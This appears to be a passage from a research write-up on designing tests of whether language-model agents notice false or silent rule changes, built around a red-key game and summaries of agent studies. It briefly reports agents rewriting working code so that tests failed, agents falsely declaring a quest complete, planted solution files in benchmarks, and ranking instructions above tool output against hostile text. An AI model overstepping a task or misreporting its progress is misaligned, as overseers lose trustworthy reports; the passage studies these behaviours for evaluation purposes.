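| Cell | Text-follower | Feedback-follower | Goal-pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, no announcement | Red | Red | Red |
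| Change, announced | Blue | Red, then blue | Blue |
| Change, not announced | Red in every round | Red, then blue | Red, then blue |
| No change, announced | Blue in every round | Red | Blue, then red |

Only the false announcement distinguishes all three agents. The goal-pursuer will usually believe it at first, and loses little by doing so. Reaching the exit takes 12 moves with the right key and 30 if the agent fetches the wrong key first, so an agent that thinks the announcement is probably true should try the blue key first. The agent's behavior after the blue key fails provides the evidence about goal pursuit.

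An agent that follows text but also switches after any failure would fetch blue and then red in round six, as a goal-pursuer would. Their behavior can differ in round seven, when the prompt still contains the false announcement but also records that the red key opened the exit in round six. An agent that puts the announcement first will fetch the blue key again and waste another 18 moves, while a goal-pursuer will go straight for red. Some ambiguity remains, because an agent that just repeats its last success will also choose red.

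An agent pursuing its goal should keep trying the blue key a little longer if the lock is unreliable. Suppose the agent gives the announcement a 95% chance of being true, and that a working key fails in one round out of ten and a wrong key in seven out of ten. After the blue key fails once, the odds in favour of the announcement fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 7, so the agent should still be 73% confident in it. After a second failure, its confidence should drop to 28%, and it should go back to the red key.

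### Text that contradicts what the agent can see

No published experiment seems to have a language-model agent play a game after a false announcement of a rule change. A few game experiments come close. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), players of a coordination game receive corrupted reports of other players' moves, not of the rules. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), an agent uses success and failure to correct wrong beliefs about the game, but those beliefs come from the model itself.

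Models can also override true game text. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) describes a farming game whose formal rules lacked a line that common sense would supply, so a player who bought or grew one item lost any goods of other kinds. Models often let the player keep those goods anyway. An agent that ignores an announced rule change may likewise have taken the announcement for a mistake.

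The clearest evidence on false text comes from coding agents. Developers describe a project's conventions in an instruction file that the agent reads first, and these files go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) flagged potentially stale references in the files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. They had Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each add a feature to every project. Each feature involved four or five choices between the two conventions.

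Of 720 choices, 90.1% matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

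These agents could see the conflict, so the experiment mainly measures which source they treat as having authority. Xu and Wu attribute the result to developers training models to put instructions above tool output, which protects the models against hostile text in files and web pages. The instruction file counts as an instruction, while the code reaches the model only as tool output. In the red-key game, an announcement in the prompt would have the same advantage over the message that a key has failed. An agent that kept fetching the blue key could therefore be following its trained ranking of sources, rather than being indifferent to the exit. The experimenter could check this by putting the false text on a sign inside the game.

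A stale convention also differs from a false statement about a key, because obeying the convention can serve the user's goal. The user might want new code to follow the file even if older code doesn't, whereas fetching a key that doesn't open the exit doesn't help anyone reach it.

Agents can also receive false information as feedback. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia-like pages. They kept the prompt and tools the same but returned the right pages, misleading pages or no evidence. The scores below measure how closely the agent's words matched the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

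| Model | Right pages | No evidence | Misleading pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Both models did far worse with misleading pages than with none. But when only the early results were misleading and later searches could return the right pages, Qwen scored 39.1, close to its normal level. These models are old, and the task is not a game. Still, Qwen's recovery suggests that an agent can recover from a false announcement if the game keeps giving accurate results.

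Wrong advice from users seems to have a similar effect. In *XYEval* (2026), agents that failed tended to follow misleading suggestions early in the run. Successful agents either saw the flaw at once or gradually used their tools to gather evidence against the advice.

### A notice without the details

A notice about a change can be true but too vague to help. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simple calendar, task-list and mail services. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling an event. The service then silently changed one detail, for instance by renaming the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests", and the agent got a similar task. The service still accepted requests in the old form but ignored the outdated field, so it saved the event without participants. The agent could find the mistake only by checking the saved event.

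Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of final tasks when the documentation fully described the new version. The table shows how this rate changed with various additions.

| Addition | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Version numbers and a notice that the service was updated, pointing to the documentation | 50% |
| Instruction to check the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% |
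| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% |
| Instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% |

The notice barely helped, although it told the agent that something had changed and where to find the details. A direct instruction in the right place made every agent search the documentation, so the agents were able to look up the change but rarely did so when the notice told them about it. A forewarning should help more in the red-key game, because the agent there learns that a key has failed without having to check.

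Telling the agent to read the documentation barely helped when the documentation left out the answer. In another set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value (priority from 1 to 4) but didn't state which end was highest. The success rate was 23% with nothing added and 25% with the instruction next to the request. Checking the saved result raised the rate to 69%, but took more than three times as many model calls as a task for which the agent had valid experience.

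Agents in a game may also get partial information from each other. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, eight agents played one attempt each, and each left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. In an example with GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes accumulated guesses about what had ended each attempt. Across the games, this model's notes contained 24% of the facts about the rules, compared with 47% when the writer could read the record of every earlier attempt. The later agents worked from incomplete and partly speculative descriptions of the rules, although nobody had tried to mislead them.

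### Evidence that agents find but don't use

Agents can also ignore helpful information that they find on their own. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three existing tests of agents, none of which was a game. In two of the tests the solution was in a file with an obvious name, and in the third a documented command returned it.

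| Test | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (terminal tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover the models GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A. Lack of ability doesn't explain the gap. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B completed 55.9% of tasks when the solution was in a file and 76.25% when the same solution was in its prompt. More reasoning raised the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used the file from 11% to 37%.

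Agents in the terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues usually noticed an unexpected obstacle, so agents that ignore a solution file may not ignore evidence of a rule change as readily. An obstacle blocks the planned route, whereas an agent can overlook a solution file and carry on with its plan. Engländer and colleagues therefore come closer to measuring whether agents spot an unannounced shortcut.

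How an agent tests its beliefs also matters. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes other triples to learn whether they fit. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6 and the rule is "any increasing numbers". A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" can keep testing triples like 8, 10, 12 and get a yes every time without discovering the mistake. Testing 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, which would show that the guess is wrong.

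Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven model setups on 80 games each, with up to 45 turns per game. Most setups proposed far more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, proposed about two contradicting triples for every three that fitted. Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answered, proposed about one for every seven.

Prompts that encouraged the models to consider counterexamples raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. These averages match those of the six setups that reasoned before answering. Among the five that didn't, one prompt raised the average from about 19% to 25%, while the other lowered it to 13%. Proposing triples that fit the current guess can also help, since a triple that breaks the rule shows that the guess is too broad.

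*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that current agents explore by varying their outputs rather than by updating a model of what they are investigating. This is hard to reconcile with the blicket experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually worked out the new rule once it had lit the machine under that rule.

The number game points to a possible flaw in false-announcement tests. If both keys opened the exit after round six, an agent that believed the announcement would fetch the blue key, win, and have no reason to try the red one. The test can show whether the agent would correct the false information only if acting on it leads to a visible failure.

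### Controls for a sound test

Even with all four cells, a test of rule changes needs several controls. The table shows how each could work in the red-key game.

| Control | Version in the red-key game |
|---|---|
| Neutral notice of equal length | "The outer wall is no longer painted brown. The paint is grey." |
| Proof that the agent met the change | A record of which key the agent carried to the exit in each round |
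| Solvability check | A program that knows the rules gets out within the move limit |
| No-change control | The same ten rounds, with the red key working throughout |
| Phase without feedback | "Round over." after rounds nine and ten, whatever happens |
| Check for suspicion of a test | A question to a copy of the agent after the last round |
| Swapped colours | The blue key works first in half of the games |

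The neutral notice shows whether adding any text, whatever it says, makes the agent more careful, as the length-matched prompts in *WITNESS* did for advice. It should appear in the same place as the real announcement, because Xu and colleagues got 29% or 99% success from the same instruction depending on where they put it. The experimenter should also check what messages the harness adds. In *WITNESS*, Ning and colleagues use a harness that marks rules with conflicting evidence as disputed and notifies the agent when its last two attempts were identical. In a silent condition, such messages would help the agent notice the change.

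Tests need to record whether the agent encountered the change, because disclosure can alter how often the agent reaches the point where it could fail. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a grid game in which agents sometimes stopped and wrongly declared the quest complete. Adding one true sentence about what completed the quest cut these false declarations from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. It also cut the number of games in which the agent stopped from 43 to 10. The share of stops with a false declaration therefore fell from 42% to zero. That is probably a real improvement, but with only ten stops, a true rate as high as 26% would produce no false declarations about 5% of the time.

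A solvability check should cover the text as well as the game. AGNI required fresh attempts to succeed on each changed task. Liu also required that a program solve every version of a game, that random play almost never reach the goal, and that a reference model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeed with a 300-character statement of the rules but fail without one. The model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with the statement and 0.6% without it. Several statements that contained every rule failed this check until Liu reworded them, so an announcement can be true and complete and still not work. False text can also get into a test by accident. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data in AgentDojo, a test for tool-using agents, behave differently from their descriptions.

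The tests by Xu and colleagues with incomplete documentation show why a no-change control is useful. Agents succeeded in 100% of tasks when their experience was still valid, 63% with no experience and 23% with outdated experience. A silent change therefore lowered the success rate by 77 percentage points, 37 from losing the benefit of experience and 40 from being misled by it. The experimenter couldn't separate these two effects without the group that had no experience.

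Xu and colleagues also tested every change in both directions, as with the swapped colours, so that a model's default assumptions couldn't favour one version. Agents without experience always succeeded when January was month 1, but succeeded in only 40% of runs when it was month 0.

As in the animal experiments, the phase without feedback tests what the agent has retained. The agent has already had a chance to learn which key works, so its choices in rounds nine and ten reflect what it remembers rather than its reaction to the latest message.

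An agent may also ignore a false announcement because it suspects a trick, which would make it look like an agent that follows feedback. Engländer and colleagues checked for a similar suspicion by having another model read the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the planted solution but did not use it. The model found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent preferred its own approach. However, an agent's reasoning may omit a suspicion, and asking about it during play could create one. Asking a copy of the agent after the last round avoids creating suspicion during play.

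### How many runs

Small differences in success take many runs to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of games in one condition and 75% in another. An experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With *p̄* = 0.675 as the average of the two rates, the number of runs in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² / 0.15² ≈ 152.

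The two conditions together need 304 runs.

Comparing how much two models gain from disclosure takes more runs. Suppose announcing a change raises one model's success rate from 60% to 75% but leaves another's at 60%. Detecting this 15-point difference in gains takes about 317 runs per condition, or 1,268 in total, because the experimenter has to estimate four success rates and the random errors in all four add up.

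These figures assume independent runs, but five runs on the same grid are not independent, because a layout that confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again. If the correlation between runs on one grid is 0.3, the experimenter needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many runs, or about 335 per condition, with five on each of 67 grids. Xu and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their errors from variation between tasks, not between single runs.

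Playing the same grids in both conditions can reduce the number of games needed. For example, an agent might succeed on 75% of grids with the announcement and 60% without it. If it succeeds on 20% of grids only with the announcement and on 5% only without it, about 85 pairs of games are enough to detect the difference.
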